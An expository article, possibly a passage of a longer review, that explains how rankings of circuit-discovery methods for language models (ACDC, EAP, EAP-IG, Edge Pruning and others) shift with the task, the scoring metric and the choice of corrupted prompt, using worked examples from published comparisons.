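# How rankings of interpretability methods depend on the task and the corrupted prompt

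## Circuits, corrupted prompts and how methods are scored

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. For language models, much of this work consists of finding circuits, which are small sets of a model's components and connections that carry out one behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name. Researchers have built many methods that find circuits automatically. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that includes thirteen of them. Researchers rank the methods by running them on a few tasks and scoring the resulting circuits, and the ranking often changes with the task.

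*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tested several methods on Llama-3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, including two closely related ones whose ranking reversed between tasks. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) scores the connections between components, while node attribution patching with integrated gradients (NAP-IG) scores the components themselves. On indirect object identification, where the model has to name the person who receives something, NAP-IG got 0.42 and EAP-IG 2.08 (higher is better). On multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, NAP-IG got 1.87 and EAP-IG 1.05. The scoring rule was the same for both tasks, so anyone who had tested only one task would have picked the worse of the two methods for the other.

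### Nodes, edges and circuits

The models in these comparisons are transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers. Most layers contain attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Every head and MLP reads from a shared running total, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it.

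A node is usually one attention head or one MLP, and an edge is the connection from an earlier node to a later one. The residual stream adds up the outputs of all earlier nodes to form each node's input, so a researcher can change what one node receives from another and leave everything else alone. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in most early circuit work, has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in it. Some papers split each head into its query, key and value inputs, so edge counts for the same model differ a little.

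A circuit is a subgraph of this network of nodes and edges that is supposed to carry out a given behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit operationally as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task. They add that this definition depends on the method, so changing the graph, the way edges are selected or the measure of success will yield a different circuit.

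### Activation patching on one prompt

Most circuit methods either perform activation patching or approximate it. The standard illustration is the indirect object identification (IOI) task. An example of a clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave an apple to", so that nothing in the sentence favours Mary over John.

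The procedure has three runs. In the clean run, the researcher feeds in the clean prompt, stores the activation (output vector) of every component, and records the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score the model assigns to a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. Suppose the difference between the two logits is 4.0. In the corrupted run, the researcher does the same with the corrupted prompt, and the difference is near 0. In the patched run, the researcher feeds in the clean prompt again, but replaces one attention head's output with its value from the corrupted run and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the difference drops from 4.0 to 1.0, the head has an effect of 3.0 on this prompt. If it stays at 4.0, patching this head alone has no effect.

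A result of zero can mean that the head has no part in the behaviour, or that it does something necessary that is the same on both prompts. For example, a head that registers "a person's name should come next" would have nearly the same activation whether John or Sally gives the apple, so swapping the two values has almost no effect. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that this kind of patching removes only the information that varies between the prompts. The choice of corrupted prompt therefore determines which parts of the model can show up.

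Makou and colleagues call the direction just described noising, and it tests whether a component is necessary. The opposite direction, denoising, restores a clean activation in a corrupted run and tests whether the component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. The researcher can replace a node's output, which changes what every later node receives, or patch an edge, which changes what a single later node receives and so isolates one connection. Replacement values can also come from sources other than the corrupted prompt, such as zeros or an average over many prompts. Ablation is the general term for all of these.

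### Five tasks and their corrupted prompts

Five tasks recur in the comparisons. The table shows one pair of prompts for each.

| Task | Clean prompt | Expected answer | Corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to | Mary | When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave an apple to |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | any of 33 to 99 | The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17 |
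| Docstring completion | `def port(self, load, size, files, last):` then `:param load: …`, `:param size: …`, `:param` | files | the same lines with `user` in place of `load` and `context` in place of `size` |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are | The key on the cabinet |
| Arithmetic | The sum of 27 and 64 is: | 91 | The sum of 42 and 29 is: |

The greater-than task comes from Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. It has many right answers, so they measured the total probability of the years above the start year minus the total probability of the rest:

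$$\sum_{y>YY} p_y \;-\; \sum_{y\le YY} p_y$$

Here $YY$ is the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ is the probability of ending on the digits $y$. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 prompts. The corrupted prompt always starts in year "01". After patching, a component that normally promotes years above 32 will instead promote years above 01, many of which are wrong for the clean prompt.

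Docstring completion asks a small model to continue the documentation of a Python function with the next argument name. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, noticed that at least three algorithms could solve the task: looking up which argument follows the last one documented, counting lines, or excluding the names already used. To isolate the lookup, they padded the function definition with extra arguments that make the other two algorithms fail. The model's accuracy fell from about 75% to 56%. The table shows the simpler version, which Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) give as their example in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the padded template, with two filler arguments before the three that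 matter and one after. Papers that report results on "docstring" can therefore be using somewhat different prompts.

A corruption distribution is the rule a researcher uses to generate corrupted prompts from clean ones. Under most such rules, the corrupted prompt must have as many tokens as the clean one because, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) explains, methods such as EAP-IG match activations position by position. The rules can otherwise differ widely. For IOI, *MechRL* (2026) shuffles the names so that a different person becomes the right answer, whereas the table's version leaves no right answer. For docstrings, *MechRL* shuffles the arguments without adding new words. Mueller and colleagues say that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task, so their benchmark fixes one for every clean prompt.

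### How the methods find circuits

Exact edge patching patches every edge in turn and records the change in output. Each edge requires a forward pass (one run of the model on a prompt), so GPT-2 small needs more than thirty thousand passes. The scores are exact for single edges, but they can be misleading about the effect of changing thousands of edges together.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all those runs with one estimate per edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used it to find circuits. In the notation of Hanna and colleagues, the score of the edge from node $u$ to node $v$ is

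$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(s)$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and the corrupted prompt, $L$ is a loss (usually the task metric with its sign flipped), and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the slope of that loss with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt $s$. The formula multiplies how much the activation would change by how strongly the output responds to small changes. If $u$'s output were a single number that falls from 2 to 0, and the slope were −1.5, the estimate would be (0 − 2) × (−1.5) = 3: the loss would rise by 3. Two forward passes and one backward pass (the computation that yields the slopes) give every edge its score. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest scores.

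The weak point is the slope. It describes the response at the clean prompt only, and if the loss happens to be flat there, EAP assigns the edge a score near zero even when a full replacement would change the output a great deal. EAP-IG averages the slope over several points on the way from the corrupted to the clean prompt:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

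In one version, EAP-IG-inputs, $x$ and $x'$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts (the vectors that enter the first layer), and the model runs on each blend of them. Five steps are usually enough. The other version, EAP-IG-activations, blends the activations inside the network separately for each layer, so the computation it needs grows with the depth of the model.

Node attribution patching (NAP) uses the same product but takes the slope with respect to a node's own output, so it scores nodes. NAP-IG adds the averaging. In the benchmark, both methods score single neurons, meaning single dimensions of a node's output vector. Mueller and colleagues count a whole node as all its outgoing edges, and a neuron as the corresponding fraction of that. Node-level circuits therefore use up their allowance of edges quickly, which probably explains their generally poor scores and makes NAP-IG's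 win on multiple-choice questions more surprising.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) presented in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, starts with the whole graph and prunes edges, working backwards from the output. At each edge it substitutes the corrupted activation and computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the pruned model's predictions have moved from the full model's. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the edge. Later decisions depend on earlier ones, so the order of the search can affect the result.

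The same paper adapted two older pruning methods for comparison. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that gives each component a number between 0 and 1, which sets the blend of its clean and corrupted activations. A penalty on the mask's size pushes the numbers toward 0, and after training the researcher rounds each one to 0 or 1. HISP (head importance score for pruning) multiplies the difference between a component's clean and corrupted outputs by the slope of the metric, takes the absolute value and keeps the top *k* components. Conmy and colleagues note that this is the same as attribution patching except for the absolute value. HISP in the 2023 comparisons and NAP in the 2025 benchmark are therefore closely related.

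Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) also trains a mask, but over edges. It estimates each edge's probability of belonging to the circuit and uses the final probabilities as scores. During training, it keeps some edges intact, fully replaces others and blends the original and replacement values for the rest, most often when an edge's probability is near one half. The training objective rewards predictions close to the full model's and penalises large circuits.

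Information flow routes (IFR) scores edges without a corrupted prompt or an intervention. It gives an edge a high score when the vector one node writes is close to the vector the next node reads, on the assumption that the first vector supplied much of the second. Changing the corruption rule therefore doesn't affect IFR's edge scores, but it can change the grades its circuits later receive.

### Faithfulness, CPR and CMD

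The earliest comparisons graded a method by how well it recovered a circuit that people had found by hand. Loosening a method's threshold adds both hand-found edges and other edges to its circuit. The ROC curve plots the share of hand-found edges included against the share of other edges included as the threshold changes. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for guessing. The Jaccard index is a simpler measure of overlap, equal to the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges with 50 in common have an index of 50/150, or 0.33.

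Overlap requires a known answer, and the known answer may be wrong or incomplete. Faithfulness avoids the need for one. The researcher runs the model on clean prompts but gives every edge outside the circuit its corrupted activation, and checks how much of the behaviour survives. Writing $i_e = 1$ for an edge inside the circuit and $i_e = 0$ for one outside, the input to node $v$ becomes

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \big[\, i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u \,\big]$$

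In this formula $z_u$ is the output of $u$ during the test itself, after whatever corruption has already reached it. Mueller and colleagues then define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $N$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer and the alternative, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with everything corrupted. If the full model has a difference of 4.0, the empty circuit 0 and the circuit 3.0, faithfulness is 0.75. It can exceed 1. Models contain components that work against the right answer, and a circuit that omits them can outdo the whole model.

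Faithfulness depends on the size of the circuit, and methods differ in the sizes they favour. The benchmark therefore measures it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and condenses the curve into two numbers. With $k$ for the share of edges and $C_k$ for the circuit of that size, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit-model distance (CMD) are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

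CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best. Two invented methods at five sizes show how the numbers can part ways:

| Share of edges *k* | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, faithfulness | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Method B, faithfulness | 0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.27 | 0.37 |

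For method A, the trapezoidal rule gives 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.89. Method B scores better on CPR and worse on CMD because its circuits exaggerate the behaviour. CPR is suited to finding the components that promote a behaviour, and CMD to reproducing the model's whole computation, including the parts that hinder the behaviour. The two metrics are also computed on different circuits, because the benchmark picks the edges with the highest scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD. The reversal on Llama-3.1 8B appears in CPR but not in CMD, where EAP-IG does better on both tasks.

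A high CPR mostly reflects the faithfulness of large circuits, because the integral gives small ones little weight. Eight of the ten sizes are at or below 20% of the edges, where an interpretable circuit would have to be, but they span only a fifth of the axis. The single measurement at 50% has a weight of 0.4 in the trapezoidal sum. The full model has a faithfulness of 1 by definition, which adds 0.25 to every method's CPR. Circuits of randomly chosen edges score about 0.25 on IOI in GPT-2 small, as expected if they recover nothing until more than half the edges are included.

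Every faithfulness score depends on both the circuit and the ablation used to compute it. Miller and colleagues found the scores highly sensitive to small changes in the ablation method, and Seth and colleagues cite them as warning that such a change can reverse the ranking of methods.

### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Once methods have scores on several tasks, a rank correlation expresses how far two orderings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Take four methods and three tasks:

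| Method | Rank on task 1 | Rank on task 2 | Rank on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Kendall's tau counts pairs. Four methods form six pairs. A pair is concordant if both tasks put the same method ahead, and discordant otherwise:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant} - \text{discordant}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Only the pair A–B changes order between tasks 1 and 2, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Between tasks 1 and 3, A–B and C–D keep their order and the other four pairs flip, so tau is (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33.

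Spearman's rho uses the difference $d$ between each method's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For tasks 1 and 2, the squared differences add up to 2, and rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. For tasks 1 and 3, they add up to 16, and rho is 1 − 96/60 = −0.6. Squaring makes rho more sensitive to a method that moves several places. Tau is easier to interpret, since a tau of 0.67 means that five of the six pairs agree. With only four methods and no ties, tau can take seven values, so one swapped pair changes it by 1/3. Neither coefficient depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so a swap between scores of 0.98 and 0.99 counts as much as one between 0.4 and 2.

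The orders on tasks 1 and 3 match the CPR rankings of four real methods on Llama-3.1 8B, for IOI and multiple-choice questions respectively, if A is EAP-IG-inputs, B is EAP, C is NAP-IG and D is NAP.

### What a ranking claim asserts

A ranking claim is a claim that one method is better than another over some range of tasks, models and corruptions. For example, Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs performs best on average on both CPR and CMD. Their claim covers the benchmark's 11 cells, each a combination of one task and one model, with one fixed corruption rule per task. A method can have the best average and still score worse than another method in several cells, so the claim is true despite the reversal on Llama-3.1 8B.

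Readers tend to want such a sentence to mean something stronger. One stronger reading is that the method ranks first in every cell, which a single counterexample refutes. Another is that it will rank first on the next, untried task. Support for that prediction depends on how many tasks the evidence covers and how much the ranking changed among them. Seth and colleagues rely on this prediction when they recommend EAP-IG as the default in a library that accepts users' own data.

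Rankings of methods are also easy to confuse with rankings of components or circuits, because the same papers report them side by side, often with the same statistics. A ranking of components orders the heads, MLPs or edges within one model by their importance for one task. A ranking of circuits orders finished subgraphs, for instance by faithfulness at a given size. A ranking of methods orders the procedures that produced the circuits, and it is not very informative unless it draws on many circuits per method.

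Agreement at one level is weak evidence of agreement at the others. Syed and colleagues found that EAP's edge scores fit exact patching scores poorly on the docstring task, with an R² of 0.27 (exact patching explained about a quarter of the variation). EAP still recovered the known circuits better than ACDC, which performs real patching, on two of their three tasks. Makou and colleagues extracted circuits for a copying task from prompts with common tokens and from prompts with rare tokens. The two sets of edges were visibly different, but each also worked on the other prompts. Hanna and colleagues found circuits that overlap heavily with a reference circuit but fail to reproduce the model's behaviour. A high correlation between two lists of edge scores is therefore no evidence that a ranking of methods is stable.

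## The first comparisons on IOI, greater-than and docstring completion

The ranking of circuit-finding methods began in 2023, when Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC, subnetwork probing and HISP on the same tasks. They checked the results against circuits that other researchers had already traced by hand for IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small, and for docstring completion in a four-layer model with attention heads but no MLPs. They also included two tiny transformers built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into a network's weights, and an induction task (continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text) that had no reference circuit.

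### How people made the answer keys

| Task | Edges in the model | Edges in the key | Corrupted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 32,923 | 1,041 (3.2%) | three unrelated names |
| Greater-than | 32,923 | 262 (0.8%) | start year ending in 01 |
| Docstring | 1,377 | 37 (2.7%) | random argument names in the definition and the docstring |

None of the three circuits came as a ready list of edges. For IOI, the original researchers had sorted 26 attention heads into groups by function. Conmy and colleagues connected every head in a group to every head in the groups it feeds, then added all the connections between those heads and the MLPs, which the original analysis had left out. The published greater-than circuit has so many connections into the queries of its middle-layer heads that they would have made up more than half of the reference edges, so Conmy and colleagues kept only those from early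 MLPs. The docstring edges are connections that Heimersheim and Janiak thought important but could not test, because they had no software for patching single edges.

Conmy and colleagues also ran each key as a circuit. The IOI key kept a logit difference of 3.24 out of the model's 4.11, and the greater-than key kept a probability difference of 0.72 out of 0.84. The docstring key scored −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so it favours wrong argument names. At a low threshold, ACDC found a 258-edge docstring circuit that scored 0.58. A high overlap score on docstring therefore means that a method's circuit matches two researchers' account of the model, but it is weak evidence that the circuit does the task.

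The researchers who traced these circuits had also used different ablations. According to Miller and colleagues, the IOI team replaced activations with averages at particular token positions, the docstring team restored clean activations in corrupted runs, and the greater-than team patched whole paths with corrupted activations. ACDC patches edges with corrupted activations at every position, which is closest to the greater-than procedure. A method can be penalized for omitting an edge that isn't needed under its own ablation. Miller and colleagues showed this on the two Tracr models, where the 2023 reference circuits listed the edges needed under zero ablation, while the methods used corrupted activations. When the reference circuits matched the ablation and all the methods scored edges, ACDC, subnetwork probing and HISP all recovered the circuits perfectly.

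Researchers still use hand-made circuits but disagree about what belongs in them. The docstring reference in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) includes heads 0.2 and 0.4 (the first number is the layer), which Conmy and colleagues had dropped as irrelevant to these prompts. It is also doubtful that a task has only one right circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that EAP produced different circuits when only the names in the IOI prompts changed.

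### ACDC, subnetwork probing and HISP

The table gives the AUC for recovering the edges of each key. All results use corrupted activations. The objective was a low KL divergence from the full model in the first three columns and the task's own metric, such as the logit difference on IOI, in the last three.

| Task | ACDC, KL | Subnetwork probing, KL | HISP, KL | ACDC, task metric | Subnetwork probing, task metric | HISP, task metric |
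|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | **0.869** | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.589 | 0.707 | **0.836** |
| Greater-than | **0.853** | 0.806 | 0.693 | 0.461 | **0.812** | 0.706 |
| Docstring | **0.982** | 0.937 | 0.805 | **0.972** | 0.942 | 0.821 |

With KL divergence as the metric, ACDC ranks first, subnetwork probing second and HISP third on all three tasks. With the task metric, a different method ranks first on each task, and the order on IOI is the reverse of the order on docstring completion (a Kendall's tau of −1). The choice of metric, which a reader could easily take for a detail, therefore determines whether the ranking depends on the task.

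Part of the instability in the rankings comes from scoring edges. Subnetwork probing and HISP rate nodes, so Conmy and colleagues converted their output by keeping every edge between two kept nodes. When they scored all three methods on nodes instead, the ranking for a given metric was the same on every task. With KL divergence, ACDC came first, followed by subnetwork probing and then HISP. With the task metric, subnetwork probing moved ahead of ACDC, although the two were almost level on docstring (0.941 and 0.938).

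ACDC's low scores with the task metric may be due to its rule of keeping an edge only if removing it makes the metric worse. This rule discards edges that feed components working against the right answer. The IOI key includes heads of this kind, and ACDC never recovered them when it used the logit difference. Some of the resulting circuits also overshot, with logit differences above 15.

ACDC's AUC of 0.461 on greater-than is below the 0.5 expected from guessing, even though the paper's best-known result comes from a run with the same metric. In that run, ACDC selected 68 edges, all of them in the key, which is a quarter of the key. The AUC covers every threshold, and Conmy and colleagues joined the measured points in the least favourable way, so a method with one excellent setting can still score below 0.5.

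HISP's scores with KL divergence may be unreliable. Syed and colleagues point out that the KL divergence between a model and itself is zero, its minimum, so its gradient at the clean prompt is also zero. Attribution patching multiplies by this gradient, so all its scores would be zero. HISP relies on the same gradient. The more reliable result in the first three columns is therefore ACDC's lead over subnetwork probing, which is about 0.05 on each task.

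ACDC's lead does not hold for every task and ablation. On the Tracr model that reverses lists, ACDC has the best AUC according to the main text, but the appendix lists 0.200 for ACDC and 0.577 for HISP. When zeros replaced the corrupted activations, ACDC recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly, but on IOI with KL divergence it scored 0.539 and HISP led with 0.792. Conmy and colleagues called ACDC the best method overall, but wrote in an appendix that results varied too much between tasks to draw general conclusions about which method to use.

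### EAP against ACDC

Later in 2023, Syed and colleagues tested EAP on the same three tasks. Their title's claim that attribution patching outperforms ACDC holds for the average AUC, but ACDC with KL divergence beat EAP on one task. That task was most likely docstring, where ACDC had already reached 0.982. EAP cannot work with KL divergence and had to use the task metric, so this comparison changes both the method and the metric.

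Syed and colleagues also used the docstring task to examine EAP's errors. EAP overestimated the effect of patching by about a factor of two, and the worst cases they studied were edges from the token and position embeddings. They got better results by running ACDC on the subgraph EAP had kept than by using EAP alone, so they recommended using the two methods in sequence.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PAHQ*, published a new set of scores for the same three tasks while working on a faster version of ACDC. These are the AUCs with the task metric:

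| Method | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | **0.97** | 0.87 | **0.94** |
| EAP | 0.70 | **0.89** | 0.83 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| HISP | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

EAP is last on IOI and first on greater-than, and tau between the two tasks is −0.33. ACDC's scores have also changed since 2023, rising from 0.589 to 0.97 on IOI and from 0.461 to 0.87 on greater-than, while subnetwork probing and HISP are within 0.03 of their earlier scores on both tasks. The models are the same, and Wang and colleagues describe their range of thresholds as consistent with the original. The differences of about 0.4 between the two ACDC implementations are larger than most of the gaps between methods in either table.

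Other teams have added to the disagreement. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) introduced CD-T, a method that recovered the hand-made circuits slightly better than EAP on IOI and greater-than. In that comparison, ACDC often took hours and did no better than the faster methods. The new method in *IBCircuit* (2026) beat ACDC, subnetwork probing and attribution patching on IOI but lost to ACDC on greater-than. The paper suggests that greater-than is harder for the method because the task has many right answers.

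Much of the disagreement over whether EAP or ACDC is better concerns circuit size. ACDC's procedure determines how many edges to keep, while EAP ranks all the edges and the researcher sets the cut-off. On their copying task, Makou and colleagues compared ACDC and EAP-IG circuits at the size ACDC produced. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's kept only 2–15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to produce faithful circuits.

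In *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents their software library, Seth and colleagues instead gave every method the same number of nodes on IOI. ACDC recovered 13% of 15 known heads, while EAP and EAP-IG both recovered 60%. They attribute ACDC's low recovery to the conversion of its edges into a fixed number of nodes, not to its search. CD-T found none of the 15 heads in the same test, yet its circuit scored highest for preserving the model's behaviour under zero ablation.

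### EAP against EAP-IG on six tasks

In 2024, Hanna and colleagues compared EAP with EAP-IG by faithfulness rather than by overlap with hand-made circuits, which can be high even when faithfulness is low. The smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-made IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%, and the corresponding greater-than circuit had 51%.

They ran all six tasks on GPT-2 small. The comparison below covers circuits of up to 1,000 edges, or up to 2,000 where no method had found a faithful circuit with 1,000 or fewer.

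| Task | Change in the corrupted prompt | EAP-IG compared with EAP |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | third name replaces the repeated one | about equal; both level off near 0.6 |
| Gender bias | "man" or "woman" replaces a profession | about equal; both pass 0.8 |
| Greater-than | start year ends in 01 | ahead by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Capital to country | a different capital | ahead by at least 0.2 at every size |
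| Subject-verb agreement | singular subject becomes plural, or the reverse | far ahead; EAP fails completely below 1,000 edges |
| Hypernymy ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") | an item from another category | far ahead; EAP is only half faithful at 2,000 edges |

EAP-IG never does clearly worse than EAP here, so the ranking holds, but its advantage ranges from none to finding a working circuit where EAP finds a useless one. Tests on IOI and gender bias alone would have given no reason to prefer EAP-IG. Its good average in the later benchmark of Mueller and colleagues matches the results on the wider set of tasks much better than the results on IOI.

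EAP failed on subject-verb agreement because it gave too low a score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP, which a faithful circuit needs, and because it selected many heads with no incoming edges. Such heads receive only corrupted input, so Hanna and colleagues remove them before testing, and at 100 and 200 edges this left nothing of EAP's circuit. Measuring overlap did not expose the failure, since at around 250 edges EAP's circuit overlapped more than EAP-IG's with the circuit from real patching scores but was far less faithful.

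Real patching, which both methods approximate, did not always perform best either. On IOI, its circuits quickly rose above 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG stayed near 0.6. On hypernymy, EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness, but neither version of real patching did. Hanna and colleagues warn that such a circuit might score well because it leaves out heads that hinder the task.

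The ranking of EAP-IG against similar methods depends on even fewer tasks. As a check, Hanna and colleagues tested a simpler method that averages the slopes at the clean and corrupted prompts, with no steps in between. EAP-IG beat it only on subject-verb agreement. Another variant, from the software of Miller and colleagues, beat EAP-IG on IOI but lost to it on every other task.

The tasks in this set are harder to compare because they use two kinds of corrupted prompt. On IOI, the corrupted prompt leaves the model undecided, with an average logit difference of 0.03. Where the corrupted prompt names a different capital, it points to a different country and moves the logit difference from 6.12 to −6.72. Replacing an activation removes information in the first case, and in the second it also inserts evidence for a wrong answer. Three of the tasks also use a logit difference as the metric, while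 the other three use a probability difference.

### One template against thirty

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) held more of the set-up constant. They used GPT-2 small throughout and scored every circuit by its KL divergence from the full model. They also tested on held-out prompts, which earlier comparisons had not done. Their method, Edge Pruning, trains a mask much as subnetwork probing does, but over edges.

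Bhaskar and colleagues tested two versions of IOI, one with the single sentence template that Conmy and colleagues had used and one with 30 templates. With one template, Edge Pruning performed about as well as ACDC and EAP in larger circuits and slightly better in small ones. The same was true on a task of completing sentences with "he" or "she". Edge Pruning did much better than both methods on IOI with 30 templates and on greater-than with five. They suggest that scoring edges one at a time is good enough when a task has a single template or only two possible answers. The IOI results support the part about templates, since the model and the behaviour are the same in both versions.

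On the 30-template version, with 200 prompts for the search and a representative circuit size of 3.4% of the edges, the KL divergence was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP (lower is better). Choosing at random between the two names would score 0.69, so only Edge Pruning's circuit did better than chance. EAP did slightly worse with 100,000 prompts than with 200.

On greater-than, EAP did better than ACDC on very small circuits and still performed respectably with 0.5% of the edges. ACDC therefore beats EAP on IOI, while EAP has an advantage on greater-than. Wang and colleagues later found the same pattern with answer keys. This reversal is the best-supported one among these early tasks, because two teams found it with different measures and different corrupted prompts. For greater-than, Bhaskar and colleagues swap in a random value from another prompt, whereas the older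 dataset always uses 01.

The ranking still depends on the measure. When compared with the hand-made circuits, Edge Pruning's circuits scored slightly higher than ACDC's on IOI and slightly lower on greater-than, even though they had been much more faithful on greater-than. Bhaskar and colleagues also trained the mask from 12 random starting points on three of the tasks. Faithfulness hardly changed between runs, but the circuits shared only some of their edges, with pairs usually having a Jaccard index between 0.5 and 0.7. They did not test docstring. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* also leaves it out for Edge Pruning, because the official software does not support models without MLPs.

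### What three to six tasks on small models could show

The ranking of EAP and ACDC reverses between IOI and greater-than, so neither method is better on every task. Testing on a few tasks can also reveal a specific fault, such as the edge that EAP misses on subject-verb agreement, and is enough to compare the methods' speed. On 200 IOI prompts, ACDC took more than five hours, Edge Pruning 46 minutes and EAP 21 seconds. ACDC is slow on every task because it has to run the model for each edge.

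These comparisons give much less support to positive claims. A method no better than its rival would still win on all three tasks one time in eight. Researchers also chose tasks that GPT-2 small can manage, often ones that somebody had already analysed, so the tasks were not a random sample. Hanna and colleagues left out tasks that were too hard for the model, and on hypernymy they kept only the 198 prompts where it did reasonably well. The four papers are not four independent tests, because all of them include IOI and greater-than.

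These tasks are also too few to separate the possible causes of a reversal. Docstring differs from IOI in its model, the size of its graph, the origin of its key and the way researchers corrupt its prompts. Its key is also so small that one edge changes recall by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 on IOI. Any of these differences, or the task itself, might explain ACDC's score of 0.982 on docstring.

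Separating the effect of the task from that of the model requires running the same tasks on several models. Hanna and colleagues did this in part by repeating their comparison on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Pythia-2.8B, using 100 prompts per task to test faithfulness. EAP-IG again did at least as well as EAP. The complete failure on subject-verb agreement disappeared, which suggests that the failure depended on GPT-2 small as much as on the task. However, they did not test the smallest circuits in the larger models.

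## Many small models with known circuits: Tracr and InterpBench

Comparisons on trained language models cover few tasks because researchers must first trace each circuit by hand. The traced circuit can also be wrong. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) patched the components of GPT-2 small on 10,000 IOI prompts and found that some components outside the hand-traced circuit had larger effects than some inside it. It therefore chooses the circuit first and trains a model to implement it. Researchers then know which of the edges a method finds are correct and which edges it misses, and they can add tasks by writing more programs.

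### From a program to transformer weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented the compiler that makes this possible. The compiler takes programs written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small language whose operations correspond to what the parts of a transformer can do. An operation that changes each position separately becomes an MLP, and one that gathers information from other positions becomes an attention head.

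One InterpBench task is to report, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The program marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks over the current and all earlier positions. For the input "x a x", the marks are 1, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 2/3. Tracr turns the marking step into an MLP and the averaging step into a head in the next layer that attends equally to the current and all earlier positions. Each variable in the program gets its own subspace of the residual stream, so the marks don't mix with anything else. The circuit consists of this MLP, this head and the edges they use.

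Compiled models look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two features share a direction. Gupta and colleagues worried that comparing methods on such models would show little about how they work on ordinary networks.

### Training a more natural model around the circuit

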